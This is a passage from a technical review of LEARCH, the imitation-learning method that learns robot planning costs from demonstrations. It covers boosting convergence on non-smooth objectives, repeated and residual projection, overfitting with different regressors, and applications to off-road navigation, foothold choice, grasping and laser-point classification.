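Choosing the step size by line search doesn't help either. The search sets $f(x_1)$ to zero, where every slope from −2 to 2 is a valid subgradient. If the program uses 2, it selects $x_1$ again, and the search returns a step of zero. Ratliff and colleagues warned in 2007 that line search on a non-smooth objective can stop at a suboptimal point.

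This example comes from the extended version of the paper. In the conference version, Grubb and Bagnell use $|f(x_1)|+|f(x_2)|$ and regressors that are all zero at $x_2$. No algorithm could correct $f(x_2)$ with those regressors, so that example shows the limits of the regressors rather than a fault in plain boosting.

### Repeated projection

One of Grubb and Bagnell's two remedies is to fit each gradient more accurately as training goes on. Round $t$ of repeated projection works as follows:

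1. Compute a subgradient at the current function. For MMP, this takes one planner run per demonstration.
2. Fit a regressor to the subgradient, and subtract the fitted part to leave a remainder.
3. Fit the next regressor to the remainder, and continue until the round has produced $t$ regressors.
4. Add the $t$ fitted parts together and take one step against their sum.

In the two-point example, round 1 corrects only $x_1$. Round 2 fits one regressor to $x_1$ and another to $x_2$, so it corrects both. In general, the squared length of the remainder after $t$ regressors is at most $(1-\gamma^2)^t$ times that of the subgradient. With an edge of $\gamma = 0.3$, 50 regressors leave less than 1 per cent of the squared length. Later rounds therefore take nearly exact subgradient steps.

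The bounds apply to the average gap, which is the mean of $R[f_t]-R[f^*]$ over the rounds, because even an exact subgradient step can raise a non-smooth objective. For example, suppose the objective is $2|f(x_1)|+|f(x_2)|$, with $f(x_1)=0$ and $f(x_2)=1$. A step of size 0.1 using the valid subgradient $(2,1)$ changes the values to −0.2 and 0.9. This raises the objective from 1 to 1.3 but reduces the distance to the minimum from 1 to about 0.92, and the proofs are based on this distance. At least one round has a gap no larger than the average, so the bounds also hold for the best function found, which a program can keep. In MMP, the planner run already provides the objective value needed to identify that function.

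Let $G$ bound the length of the subgradients. For a strongly convex objective and step sizes $2/(\lambda t)$, Grubb and Bagnell state that

$$\text{average gap}\le\frac{G^2}{\lambda T}\Big(1+\ln T+\frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma^2}\Big).$$

If the objective is only convex, the step sizes are $1/\sqrt t$ and the bound also uses a limit $F$ on the length of the functions:

$$\text{average gap}\le\frac{F^2+2G^2}{2\sqrt T}+2FG\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma^2}-1\Big).$$

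The last term does not contain $T$, so as printed the bound never approaches zero. It would even be useless for any edge below 0.71, since convexity alone already limits the gap to $2FG$. The conference version prints the same term. However, the proof in the extended version bounds the sum of the gaps, and dividing that sum by $T$ gives

$$\frac{2FG}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma^2}-1\Big).$$

The missing $1/T$ therefore appears to be a mistake in the theorem's statement. Some constants in the proof are also slightly too small, but correcting them does not change the rate. Repeated projection converges to the lowest value, with an average gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

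### Residual projection

Grubb and Bagnell's other remedy fits only one regressor per round but remembers what the earlier ones failed to fit:

1. Compute a subgradient and add it to the stored remainder, which starts at zero.
2. Fit a regressor to this total.
3. Take a step against the fitted part.
4. Subtract the fitted part from the total, and store the rest for the next round.

The table compares plain boosting and residual projection on the two-point objective. The initial values are $f(x_1)=1.1$ and $f(x_2)=1$, the step size is 0.1, and ties go to $x_1$. The target is the total from step 1, at $x_1$ and $x_2$ in that order.

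| Round | Plain: $f(x_1)$ | $f(x_2)$ | Objective | Residual: target | $f(x_1)$ | $f(x_2)$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.2 | | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2, 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2, 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2, 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4, 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2, 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
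| 6 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4, 1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 8 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −2, 2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −2, 3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

By round 3, the unfitted gradient at $x_2$ has grown to 3, more than the 2 at $x_1$, so residual projection corrects $x_2$. If the tie in round 2 had been broken the other way, it would have corrected $x_2$ one round earlier. Plain boosting stays at an objective of 1.2. With shrinking steps, it would settle at 1, the full initial error at $x_2$.

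The proof depends on the size of the remainder. Each round adds at most $G$ to its length, and the fit then multiplies the length by at most $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, so it never exceeds $cG$, where $c=2/\gamma^2$. Over many rounds, the fitted parts add up to almost the same total as the subgradients. For convex objectives and step sizes $1/\sqrt t$, the bound is

$$\text{average gap}\le\frac{F^2}{2\sqrt T}+\frac{c^2G^2}{\sqrt T}+\frac{c^2G^2}{2T^{3/2}} .$$

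For strongly convex objectives and step sizes $1/(\lambda t)$, it is $\frac{2c^2G^2}{\lambda T}(1+\ln T+2/T)$.

The factor $c^2$ makes these guarantees very weak for a small edge. With $F=G=1$ and an edge of 0.3, residual projection needs about 24 million rounds to guarantee an average gap of 0.1. Repeated projection, with the missing $1/T$ restored, needs about 560 rounds, which would use about 155,000 regressors. These are worst-case figures and do not predict how long training takes.

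In LEARCH, the choice between repeated projection and residual projection would depend on whether planning or regression is slower. Repeated projection fits many regressors per planner run. But after 50 rounds it has fitted 1,275, compared with 50 for residual projection. Unless the regressors are linear, the robot has to evaluate all 1,275 whenever it computes a new cost.

### Experiments with the three algorithms

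Grubb and Bagnell ran plain boosting, repeated projection and residual projection on an MMP planning data set, using neural networks with five hidden units as regressors. They plotted test loss against the number of regressors, which does not reflect planning time because repeated projection needs far fewer planner runs for the same number of regressors. Their text gives no numerical results for this task and draws no conclusion from it.

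The differences were clearest in classification tasks with several classes, where the regressors were two-leaf trees. On two of the four data sets, connect4 and letter, plain boosting cycled through the same regressors and failed to converge, as in the two-point example, while both new algorithms approached the best training performance. A two-leaf tree can make only one split, so boosting is more likely to get stuck this way with two-leaf trees than with the eight- or ten-leaf trees that Ratliff and colleagues used for planning.

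### Proximal steps and bundles

A later paper, *Proximal boosting and its acceleration* (Fouillen, Boyer and Sangnier, 2020), changes the target that the regressor fits. It first moves the function's values freely to minimise the objective plus a penalty on the squared distance moved, then fits the regressor to this displacement. In the two-point example, once $f(x_1)$ reaches zero, moving it would only raise the objective, so the displacement at $x_1$ is zero and the next regressor has to correct the value at $x_2$.

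Fouillen and colleagues also tested residual projection on synthetic data. On the hinge loss, which is piecewise linear like the MMP objective, plain boosting minimized the training loss poorly. Residual projection did better, and with deep trees it came close to proximal boosting. On smooth losses, residual projection seemed to make no difference to convergence.

Better optimisation did not always improve predictions on new data, as the table shows. Each entry is the lowest validation error over a range of settings, averaged over 20 synthetic data sets, with the standard deviation in brackets.

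| Loss | Plain boosting | Residual projection | Proximal boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.64 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.23) | 0.64 (0.24) |
| Absolute error | 0.84 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.07) | 0.77 (0.05) |
| Exponential | 0.45 (0.03) | 0.46 (0.03) | 0.44 (0.03) |
| Hinge | 0.32 (0.03) | 0.36 (0.02) | 0.32 (0.02) |

For the hinge loss, residual projection had the highest validation error of the three, although it had trained better than plain boosting.

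The theory of proximal boosting has much the same limitation as the earlier results. Proximal boosting converges if its approximation errors have a finite sum, but trees of fixed size do not guarantee this. Fouillen and colleagues prove a rate only for smooth, strongly convex objectives, which they acknowledge is restrictive for a method designed for other objectives. For an edge of 0.3 and a ratio of 0.1, their bound halves the gap in 693 rounds, nine times as many as Grubb and Bagnell's bound for plain boosting.

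Proximal steps would also require a lot of computation in MMP. The hinge loss treats each example separately, so a simple formula gives the displacement. In MMP, the best new cost of one cell depends on the costs of all the other cells on the competing paths, so each boosting round would have to solve an optimisation problem over whole maps.

Bundle methods, another standard tool for objectives with kinks, keep all earlier subgradients instead of just the latest one. Each subgradient defines a tangent that lies below the convex objective, and the method moves to the point that minimises the highest of these tangents plus a penalty. In MMP, each tangent corresponds to a rival path that the planner has already found. A functional version would therefore still account for path A while correcting path B, whereas on the road, shrub and rock map, later additive rounds partly undid earlier corrections.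 However, every round would need an optimisation over functions instead of a single regression.

### Other results since 2011

Some later work proves convergence under weaker conditions, but without a rate. *Optimization by gradient boosting* (Biau and Cadre, 2017) proves that boosting converges to the lowest objective value that sums of its regressors can achieve. For regressors of fixed length chosen by inner product, the proof requires convexity and a suitable rule for shrinking the steps. For least-squares fits with a small constant step, it requires strong convexity.

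Biau and Cadre's theorems cover some losses with kinks, but only if averaging over the data smooths the kinks out. For example, the slope of $|y-f(x)|$ jumps where the prediction equals $y$. If the possible values of $y$ at a given $x$ have a bounded density, the jumps happen at different places and the average slope changes gradually. A finite sample has no such density, so Biau and Cadre suggest smoothing the data first. The theorems do not apply directly to MMP, because it has a finite set of demonstrations and its objective is not a sum of separate losses for each feature vector.

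In two recent papers, the fast rates still depend on smoothness. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) summarises results by Lu and Mazumder from 2020, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor per round for smooth, strongly convex losses and in proportion to $1/T$ for smooth losses in general. It notes that these results assume an exact search for the best regressor, while real tree-fitting programs choose one split at a time. *Gradient Regularized Newton Boosting Trees with Global Convergence* (2026) proves a rate of $1/T^2$ for a method that uses second derivatives and regressors with a positive edge. The proof requires a convex loss whose second derivatives change gradually, but in MMP they are zero on every facet and do not exist at the kinks.

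*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) comes closer to MMP. It studies boosting as a way to correct a model's predictions within many subgroups, and one of its theorems covers inexact steps on convex losses with kinks. The average gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ if the sum of the approximation errors grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Repeated projection satisfies this condition because its errors shrink geometrically.

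Plain LEARCH has no such guarantee. With an edge of 0.3, a regressor may fail to fit up to 95 per cent of the gradient's length in every round. If the objective were smooth, this error would shrink near the minimum, because the gradient itself becomes small there. In MMP, however, the gradient keeps its full size on every cell where the two paths differ, however small the gap in cost, so the error can stay large.

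### The exponentiated update as mirror descent

Grubb and Bagnell's algorithms add regressors to a function that can take any value, but a planner needs positive costs. Exponentiated LEARCH keeps costs positive. With exact gradients, it is a form of mirror descent that measures the size of a step by KL divergence instead of squared distance. Mirror descent doesn't require a smooth objective, and the objective doesn't have to be convex in the log-cost because the method takes gradients with respect to the cost.

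The argument is short enough to give for one demonstration on a plain grid. Let every cell have its own cost, starting at 1, and let the step size $\eta$ be constant and at most 1. The gradient $g_t$ is 1 on cells that only the expert path visits, −1 on cells that only the loss-augmented path visits, and 0 elsewhere. For any fixed table of positive costs $c^*$, the exponentiated rule satisfies

$$\eta\,\langle g_t,c_t-c^*\rangle=D(c^*,c_t)-D(c^*,c_{t+1})+D(c_t,c_{t+1}) ,$$

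where $D$ is the KL divergence from the previous section and the inner product is a plain sum over cells. By convexity, the left-hand side is at least $\eta$ times the gap $R[c_t]-R[c^*]$. When we add up the rounds, the first two divergences on the right cancel except at the two ends. The last one is at most $\eta^2$ times the combined cost of the two paths.

That combined cost stays bounded. The rule never raises the cost of a cell on the expert path, so if the path has $n$ cells, it never costs more than $n$. The loss-augmented path, after subtracting its loss, costs no more than the expert path. If no path has a loss above $\ell$, its full cost is at most $n+\ell$. Therefore

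$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R[c_t]-R[c^*]\big)\le\frac{D(c^*,c_1)}{\eta T}+\eta\,(2n+\ell) .$$

With $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the average gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. This rate assumes the planner finds the best loop-free path even when some loss-augmented costs are negative. On the road, shrub and rock map, the bound guarantees an average gap of at most 0.1 after about 4,000 rounds, but exact steps of size 0.6 reach an objective of zero in two rounds.

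The argument fails when a regressor $h_t$ replaces $-g_t$, because the bound on the gap then gains an extra term, $\langle g_t+h_t,\,c_t-c^*\rangle$, in every round. The edge limits the error $g_t+h_t$, but the term also depends on how far $c_t$ is from $c^*$. If the costs have a dynamic range of 1,000, a small error on a high-cost cell can outweigh correct changes on hundreds of low-cost ones, as in the swamp example.

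Ratliff and colleagues proved in 2009 that an exact exponentiated step is in a descent direction, but they had no convergence proof for the rule when a regressor approximates the gradient. Residual projection might supply the missing part of the proof, because its remainder stays bounded under any cost update rule as long as the gradients are bounded and the edge is positive. But Grubb and Bagnell's proofs use squared distances throughout, so they would need reworking for the KL divergence.

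### From training maps to new terrain

The boosting theorems above do not cover how the planner will behave on a new map. Grubb and Bagnell limit their analysis to the training objective. Biau and Cadre give an example for regression with squared error, $d$ features, and trees with $d+1$ leaves. If all the training inputs are different, boosting converges to a function that reproduces every training value exactly, including any noise, so the function may predict badly even though their theorem holds. LEARCH has usually relied on early stopping, which ends the optimisation before it converges.

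Linear MMP does have a guarantee for new examples. Suppose a program processes $T$ demonstrations one at a time, taking one subgradient step after each. Let $r_t(w_t)$ be the MMP objective on demonstration $t$, without the penalty, before the program has learned from it. If the demonstrations are independent draws from one distribution, Ratliff and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

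$$\text{expected loss on a new example}\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(w_t)+\sqrt{\frac2T\log\frac1\delta} .$$

The bound applies to the average of the weights over training, not to the final weights. Each $r_t(w_t)$ is a fair test of $w_t$ because the program has not yet used demonstration $t$ when it computes $w_t$. With losses scaled between 0 and 1 and a confidence of 95 per cent, the square-root term adds 0.24 to the bound for 100 demonstrations and 0.08 for 1,000.

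The independence assumption is hard for a robot to satisfy. Hundreds of overlapping ten-metre segments from one drive share the same weather, vegetation and operator, so they carry less information than the same number of separate drives. The bound also does not cover terrain from a different distribution, such as a desert after training in a forest. It applies to linear costs, so it does not cover cost functions built from boosted trees.

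## Choice of regressor and overfitting

The choice of regressor can strongly affect how a learned cost function performs on new terrain. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, write that following the raw functional gradient without a regressor is an "extreme form of overfitting". A large enough tree overfits nearly as much, because it can give every cell on the expert path its own leaf.

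### What each regressor can express

A linear regressor adds a fixed amount to the log-cost for each unit of a feature, whatever the other features are. This rules out some common distinctions. Suppose the features are height and colour, and the right cost is 1 for short grass, tall grass and flat grey rock, but 100 for tall grey rock. A log-linear cost function always satisfies

$$c(\text{tall, grey})\;c(\text{short, green})=c(\text{tall, green})\;c(\text{short, grey}),$$

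but here the left-hand side should be 100 and the right-hand side 1. Boosting two-leaf trees does not help, because each of them depends on a single feature and their sum obeys the same equation. A tree with three leaves can split the cells by height and then split only the tall ones by colour. In general, a tree with $J$ leaves can combine at most $J-1$ features in one rule, so the eight- and ten-leaf trees of the early experiments allowed quite specific rules.

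A single hidden unit of a neural network can respond to the difference in brightness between a cell and its surroundings, while a tree has to approximate that response in steps, using multiple splits.

The regressors also differ on terrain outside the range of the training data. Suppose the training maps contain slopes of up to 20 degrees, and a log-linear cost function has learned to add 0.1 to the log-cost per degree. A 20-degree slope then has about 7 times the cost of flat ground, and a 40-degree slope on a new map has about 55 times the cost. A tree puts the 40-degree slope in the same leaf as the steepest training slopes and gives it the same cost. A network behaves much like the tree, because its S-shaped curves flatten out. Linear extrapolation is better for slope, since steeper ground is more dangerous, but it can be much worse for brightness, as with the bright roofs that a log-linear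 cost function gave a lower cost than road. The demonstrations contain no evidence about either case, so the cost depends entirely on the shape of the regressor.

It is often hard to know in advance which shape suits a feature. Silver and colleagues give the example of ground with a strong blue tint, which could be more or less dangerous than other ground. Such a feature may be useful only in combination with others, which is a reason to try trees or networks despite the risk of overfitting.

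### Evaluating the cost function on a moving robot

The linear regressors in log-linear LEARCH add up to one weight per feature. Trees and neural networks do not combine this way, so the robot has to evaluate every one of them for each cell.

The table estimates the work per cell after 100 rounds with 50 features. It assumes fairly balanced trees, which need about 3.4 comparisons each to reach one of ten leaves.

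| Cost function | Work per cell |
|---|---|
| Linear | 50 multiplications |
| Linear, with five ten-leaf trees as extra features | 55 multiplications and 17 comparisons |
| 100 ten-leaf trees | 340 comparisons |
| 100 networks with 15 hidden units each | 76,500 multiplications |
| The same, with ten averaged networks per round | 765,000 multiplications |

If the vehicle recomputes a local map of 40,000 cells five times a second, the linear cost function needs 10 million multiplications per second and the averaged networks need 153 billion. The trees need 68 million comparisons per second, which is still manageable.

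Ratliff and colleagues point out that linear regressors also keep training fast, because the time needed to evaluate the cost function does not grow from round to round. With trees and networks, a program can avoid most of this growth by storing the log-cost of every training cell and adding only the newest regressor's output in each round, since the training maps stay the same. A vehicle's sensors keep producing new feature vectors, so it has to evaluate the full sum of regressors.

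### Four choices on overhead data

While training cost functions for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle, Ratliff and colleagues compared linear regressors, neural networks, regression trees, and linear regressors with an occasional tree added as a feature. The input features came from overhead sources such as satellite images, elevation maps and aerial laser scans, and people drew the expert paths on a picture of the terrain.

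The nonlinear regressors often overfitted, performing better on the training paths but worse on the held-out ones. The linear cost function with a few simple trees did well on both, and the researchers judged it the best overall.

They published no losses for the four choices, so the size of the differences is unknown. Their verdict reflects convenience as well as accuracy, since they valued the speed of log-linear LEARCH when they had to train quickly. Their plot of validation loss against the number of training paths stops at 40, and the trees might have done better with several hundred varied paths.

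The mixed scheme works as follows:

1. Boost linear regressors until the objective stops improving.
2. Fit one regression tree to the labelled cells of the current paths.
3. Append the tree's output to every feature vector, without adding the tree to the log-cost.
4. Return to step 1 with the longer feature vectors.

After $K$ trees, the cost function is

$$c(x)=\exp\Big(w^Tx+\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k\,h_k(x)\Big).$$

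The exponent has the same form as the cost function in MMPBoost, but this scheme adds a tree only when the linear regressors have stopped making progress, not in every round.

If new planner paths show that a tree separated the old ones by accident, the next linear rounds can lower its weight $v_k$ towards zero. In ordinary boosting, later trees can counteract a bad tree only by adding more structure. The mixed cost function also has far fewer parameters. With 50 features and five ten-leaf trees, it has 55 weights, 45 splits and 50 leaf values, whereas a hundred boosted trees of the same size have 900 splits and 1,000 leaf values.

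Ratliff and colleagues remark that engineers often wrote cost functions of this kind by hand, using a mostly linear formula with a few special cases, which makes the result plausible. However, a tree is fitted to whatever the linear function could not explain. This includes both real exceptions, such as a wall that looks like a road, and places where the person drew the path carelessly. Fitting a tree does not separate the two, so the number of trees has to stay small.

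### Why rich features invite overfitting

With few features, many cells have identical feature vectors and their labels cancel, as on the two grassy banks of the pond in an earlier example. Now suppose each cell has 50 features measured to several decimal places. The grass on the north bank, where the planner's path went, will differ slightly from the grass on the south bank in at least one feature, perhaps because it is a little browner. A tree can split on that feature and raise the cost of browner grass everywhere, even though the expert may have had no preference between the banks.

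Silver and colleagues note that complex terrain often needs dozens of features per location, so this situation is normal for an off-road robot. The number of labelled cells looks reassuringly large by comparison. Forty paths of 500 cells each contain 20,000 expert cells. But neighbouring cells on a path usually lie in the same field or wood, under the same light, and blurred image features make them even more alike. For the purpose of estimating an average, $n$ paths of $m$ cells are worth about

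$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cells, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two cells on the same path. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 20,000 cells are worth 393 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they are worth only 80, which is not many for choosing among 50 features and all their combinations.

The labels also cover very little of the map. One area in the Crusher project covered about 60 square kilometres at 60-centimetre resolution, or roughly 167 million cells. Forty expert paths of 5 kilometres each, and 40 planner paths of the same length, would label at most 0.4 per cent of those cells in a round.

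Running the planner again adds new labels where costs are too low, as it did for the rock in the example with road, shrub and rock. Overfitting can stop this correction. The expert's cells are the same in every round, while the planner's may change, so a large tree can repeatedly lower the costs of the expert's cells without affecting much other terrain. This creates a narrow low-cost corridor along each expert path. Once these corridors satisfy the margin, the loss-augmented path matches the expert path and training stops, even if costs elsewhere are wrong. On a new map, hardly any cells fall into the leaves that formed the corridors, so the planner has little to guide it.

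### Limiting the size of a regressor

A smaller tree has to put more cells in each leaf, which makes it harder to build such a corridor. Leaf size matters because the least-squares value of a leaf depends only on the proportions of planner and expert visits. A leaf with no planner visits gets −1 whether it has one expert visit or 1,000. Requiring a minimum number of visits per leaf gives limited protection, since 20 consecutive cells from one path may amount to a single observation.

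For networks, the corresponding limit is the number of hidden units. Ratliff and colleagues note that the complexity of the whole cost function grows more slowly from round to round when the regressors are strongly restricted. Small regressors therefore only delay overfitting, which gives the engineer more rounds in which to notice it and stop.

### Step size and early stopping

The step size and the number of rounds together limit how far costs can rise as well as how far they can fall. For regressors with outputs between −1 and 1, the dynamic range can be at most

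$$\exp\Big(2\sum_t\alpha_t\Big).$$

With a step size of 0.2, ten rounds allow a cost ratio of at most 55, and fifty rounds allow one of about 485 million. A preference for greener grass learned by chance does little harm if it changes costs by 20 per cent, but it can send a vehicle on a long detour if it changes them a thousandfold.

Halving the step size and doubling the number of rounds does not change this limit, but it still helps because the planner runs twice as often and can reveal a bad correction before it grows large. Training then requires more planning and, with trees or networks, leaves twice as many regressors on the robot.

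To justify early stopping in place of a penalty on large weights, Ratliff and colleagues refer to results by Rosset and colleagues from 2004, which relate the number of boosting rounds to the effective complexity of the model. Linear regression with squared error shows the connection exactly. Suppose gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and uses a step size $\eta$. In a direction where the objective has curvature $\kappa$, the weight after $T$ steps has covered a fraction

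$$1-(1-\eta\kappa)^T$$

of the distance to its final value. The curvature is large in directions in which the features vary a lot. With $\eta=0.1$ and 20 steps, a direction with curvature 1 has covered 88 per cent of the distance, and one with curvature 0.01 has covered 2 per cent. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ gives the fraction $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$ instead, which for $\lambda=0.14$ is 88 per cent and 7 per cent. Both methods mostly ignore directions in which the data hardly vary, where a chance pattern can easily produce a large weight.

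The MMP objective consists of flat facets, so these fractions do not carry over exactly. In log-linear LEARCH, the whitening matrix also rescales all directions to the same size, so in the regression example both directions would cover 88 per cent of the distance after 20 steps. This is useful if the small variation carries real information, as when a pale road differs slightly from its blurred surroundings, but if it is sensor noise, whitening amplifies the noise and early stopping no longer limits it. A common way to limit the amplification is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it.

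### Averaging networks

A network's training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same labelled cells can give quite different corrections. Ratliff and colleagues therefore trained several small networks in each round and added their average to the log-cost. If each network's output varies with variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have correlation $r$, the variance of the average of $k$ networks is

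$$r\sigma^2+\frac{1-r}{k}\,\sigma^2.$$

With $k=10$ and $r=0.3$, averaging reduces the variance by 63 per cent, all of it from the part caused by the random starting weights. All ten networks learn from the same paths, so they share any mistake those paths cause, such as assigning too high a cost to brown grass.

### Held-out paths

The right value for each of these settings depends on the problem. Ratliff and colleagues recommend comparing regressors by their performance on an independent set of example paths, and the same test can determine when to stop boosting. After each round, the program runs the planner on the held-out maps without subtracting a loss field, measures the loss of the resulting paths, and keeps the cost function with the lowest average loss. Cross-validation repeats such a test with different demonstrations held out, and Silver and colleagues list the ability to use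 it as one advantage of learning costs over tuning them by hand.

The held-out data must consist of whole paths. If it consisted of random cells, almost every one would have a near-copy a metre away in the training set, and even a regressor that had memorised a corridor would seem to generalise. Paths from a different region are a stricter test than other paths across the same fields.

A small validation set can also make comparisons between regressors unreliable. Suppose the loss varies between held-out paths with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over 20 paths then has a standard error of about 0.045, so a difference of 0.02 between two regressors could easily be due to chance. Comparing the regressors path by path removes some of this noise. But the lowest of many validation losses will usually be lower than the same regressor's loss on new terrain, because it is partly the result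 of chance. An unbiased estimate requires a separate set of paths that were not used to choose the regressor.

### Footsteps

When the task is to predict a robot's next foothold, each demonstration gives the learner even less data than a path does. An operator drove the four-legged LittleDog over rough ground by remote control, and each step gave one example of where to place a particular foot. Ratliff and colleagues used neural networks with one hidden layer of 15 units as regressors to score the 961 candidate positions.

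The features described both the movement and the terrain. The movement features included how far the foot would be from the other three feet and from its old position, and the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of supporting feet, which measures stability. The terrain features were smoothed heights and the coefficients of curved surfaces fitted to the ground around the candidate position.

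On held-out steps, the predictor favored stable cracks in the rock, as the operator did. On flat ground, where the terrain features were no help, it still produced a reasonable walking sequence, so it had also learned which steps the robot could comfortably reach. Ratliff and colleagues show both results as pictures of selected steps and don't report an average distance between the predicted and chosen positions. The program also picks one step at a time. They considered this sufficient for their terrain, but it could lead the robot into a place with no good next step.

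The choice of loss also affected generalisation. In 2007, the researchers used additive boosting and needed a loss that levelled off at 1 far from the operator's foothold. With the exponentiated version in 2009, they could use a simple squared distance, which requires very large margins for distant positions. They attributed this to the larger dynamic range of exponentiated costs.

### Grasps from 23 examples

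The smallest data set in the LEARCH papers was for a three-fingered robot hand. A person chose good grasps of animal-shaped objects in simulation, with the direction of approach already given. There were 2,496 possible grasps, from 48 settings for the roll of the hand, 13 for the spread of its fingers and 4 for the distance at which it stops before closing.

The 2009 account gives 23 examples. (The 2007 paper has 27 in its text and 23 in a caption.) For each test, the researchers held out one example and trained on the others. Rays from the fingertips and palm measured the shape of the nearby surface, which gave a very long feature vector. They shortened it to 15 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most across the training set. (The 2007 version kept ten.)

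A network with 15 inputs, three hidden units and one output has 52 weights, including the constant terms. With 22 training examples, each round has only 44 labelled grasps, so a single network could fit many arbitrary patterns. Using all 400 ray measurements instead of reducing them to 15 inputs would make the problem far worse, because the network would need 1,207 weights. The researchers also averaged ten networks per round and stopped training each one after ten iterations, a form of early stopping within the round.

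Most of the ten published predictions on held-out examples look sensible. Some differ from the person's choice only because the object is symmetrical and the hand has rotated. The program occasionally chose an unstable grasp, which Ratliff and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples and the lack of a reward for a successful grasp. They gave no success rate. The examples came from a set of object models seen from different directions and at different scales, so a held-out grasp could involve an object that also appeared in training. This would make the test easier than one on new objects.

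More examples would not have fixed every mistake. In one test, the hand grasped a shark by its fins, which a person would avoid because fins bend. The features described only shape, so the regressor could not distinguish flexible parts from rigid ones. An engineer who mistakes this for overfitting and simplifies the regressor will make the predictions worse without solving the problem.

### Classifying laser points

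Researchers have also applied LEARCH to problems without a planner. *Subgradient Optimization for Max Margin Structured Classification*, by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, describes using it to label each point in a laser scan (LADAR data) as part of a facade, a bush or a tree. In place of the planner, an inference program chooses labels for all the points together and tends to give neighbouring points the same label. Training compares the program's labels with the correct ones, as it compares two paths in navigation.

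Anguelov and colleagues had earlier solved this training problem with commercial quadratic programming software, which needed too much memory for large scenes. LEARCH's requirements grow only in proportion to the size of the problem. In 2008, Munoz and colleagues applied it to a large scan of the Carnegie Mellon campus, using a model for identifying linear structures such as power lines. Ratliff and colleagues report that the exponentiated algorithms also worked well in further LADAR experiments by Munoz and colleagues in 2009.

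A fully labelled scan gives the correct class of every point, so the learner does not have to infer costs for a whole landscape from two paths across it. The points are still far from independent, because thousands of them can lie on the same wall. Munoz and colleagues showed their 2008 results on a large region held out of training, which tests generalisation much better than holding out points from walls that are also in the training data.

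## Real planners, imperfect demonstrations and field tests

The worked examples so far assumed a planner that counts the cost of each cell on a path once, and an expert whose path has the lowest total cost under some cost function. Neither assumption held for Crusher, the off-road vehicle used in LEARCH's longest trials. Crusher's planner crosses cells at any angle and allows for the vehicle's size. The people demonstrating paths often took slightly longer routes than necessary.

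### Matching the counts to the planner

A cell's visitation count is the number that multiplies the cell's cost in the total cost of a path. For a simple grid planner, it is 1 for every cell on the path. Other planners add up costs differently, so the program has to count visits by the planner's own rule on both the expert path and the loss-augmented path.

Many planners multiply a cell's cost by √2 for a diagonal move, because the move is longer. Suppose the planner's path makes seven diagonal moves across grass and the expert's path makes ten straight ones. If the grass cost is 1, the two paths cost 9.9 and 10. A program that only counted cells would record 7 and 10, and the resulting push to lower the cost of grass would be about thirty times too strong.

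Crusher used Field D*, a planner whose paths can cross a cell boundary at any point instead of having to run between cell centres. A path may clip the corner of one cell and follow the diagonal of the next, so the distance through a cell can be anything up to √2 cell widths. Ratliff and colleagues explain that the cost of crossing a cell is proportional to this distance, so the distance serves as the visitation count.

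A vehicle also covers more ground than a line does. Many planners therefore replace the cost of each cell with a weighted average over the cells around it, a step that roboticists call configuration-space expansion. If the path runs a distance $d_x$ through cell $x$, and cell $y$ has weight $W(x,y)$ in the average around $x$, then the cost of the path and the count for cell $y$ are

$$C(P)=\sum_x d_x\sum_y W(x,y)\,c(f_y),\qquad \mu_y=\sum_x d_x\,W(x,y).$$

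Suppose the planner averages over a square of three by three cells, and its path runs straight through grass with a single bush in the next row. The bush falls inside the square at three successive positions and adds 1/9 each time, so its count is 1/3. The expert's path runs two rows further away, so its count for the bush is zero. This difference gives the learner a training example in which the bush should have a higher cost. If the program counted only the cells on the two centre lines, both paths would consist entirely of grass, and the learner would have no evidence that the expert was avoiding the bush.

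Averaging can hide a single dangerous cell. If one cell under the vehicle contains a rock and costs 90, while the other eight cost 1 each, the average is only 10.9. Some planners therefore use the highest cost under the vehicle instead. The learner then counts a visit only to the cell with the highest cost, because small changes to the other cells' costs don't affect the path's total.

The maximum also makes the objective non-convex. Suppose the expert path costs 3 and its only rival is a single position where the vehicle covers two cells, with costs $a$ and $b$. With zero loss, the objective is

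$$3-\min\big(3,\max(a,b)\big).$$

The objective is zero at $a=3$, $b=1$ and at $a=1$, $b=3$, but it is 1 at their midpoint, $a=b=2$, so it is not convex. The learner can reach the minimum by raising the cost of either cell, and which one it raises depends on the starting costs. Silver and colleagues warn that different initial cost functions may produce significantly different results. Crusher's planner averaged over a fixed radius, so it avoided this problem.

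### Demonstrations that no cost function can reproduce

Suppose a person draws a path of 12 grass cells round a tree where 10 would be enough. If all the grass has the same features and costs $c$ per cell, the two paths cost $12c$ and $10c$, so the planner's shorter path is cheaper for every positive $c$. Ratliff and colleagues call such a demonstration unachievable. They report that a high percentage of human examples have this problem to a small degree, since people often draw paths a few per cent longer than necessary.

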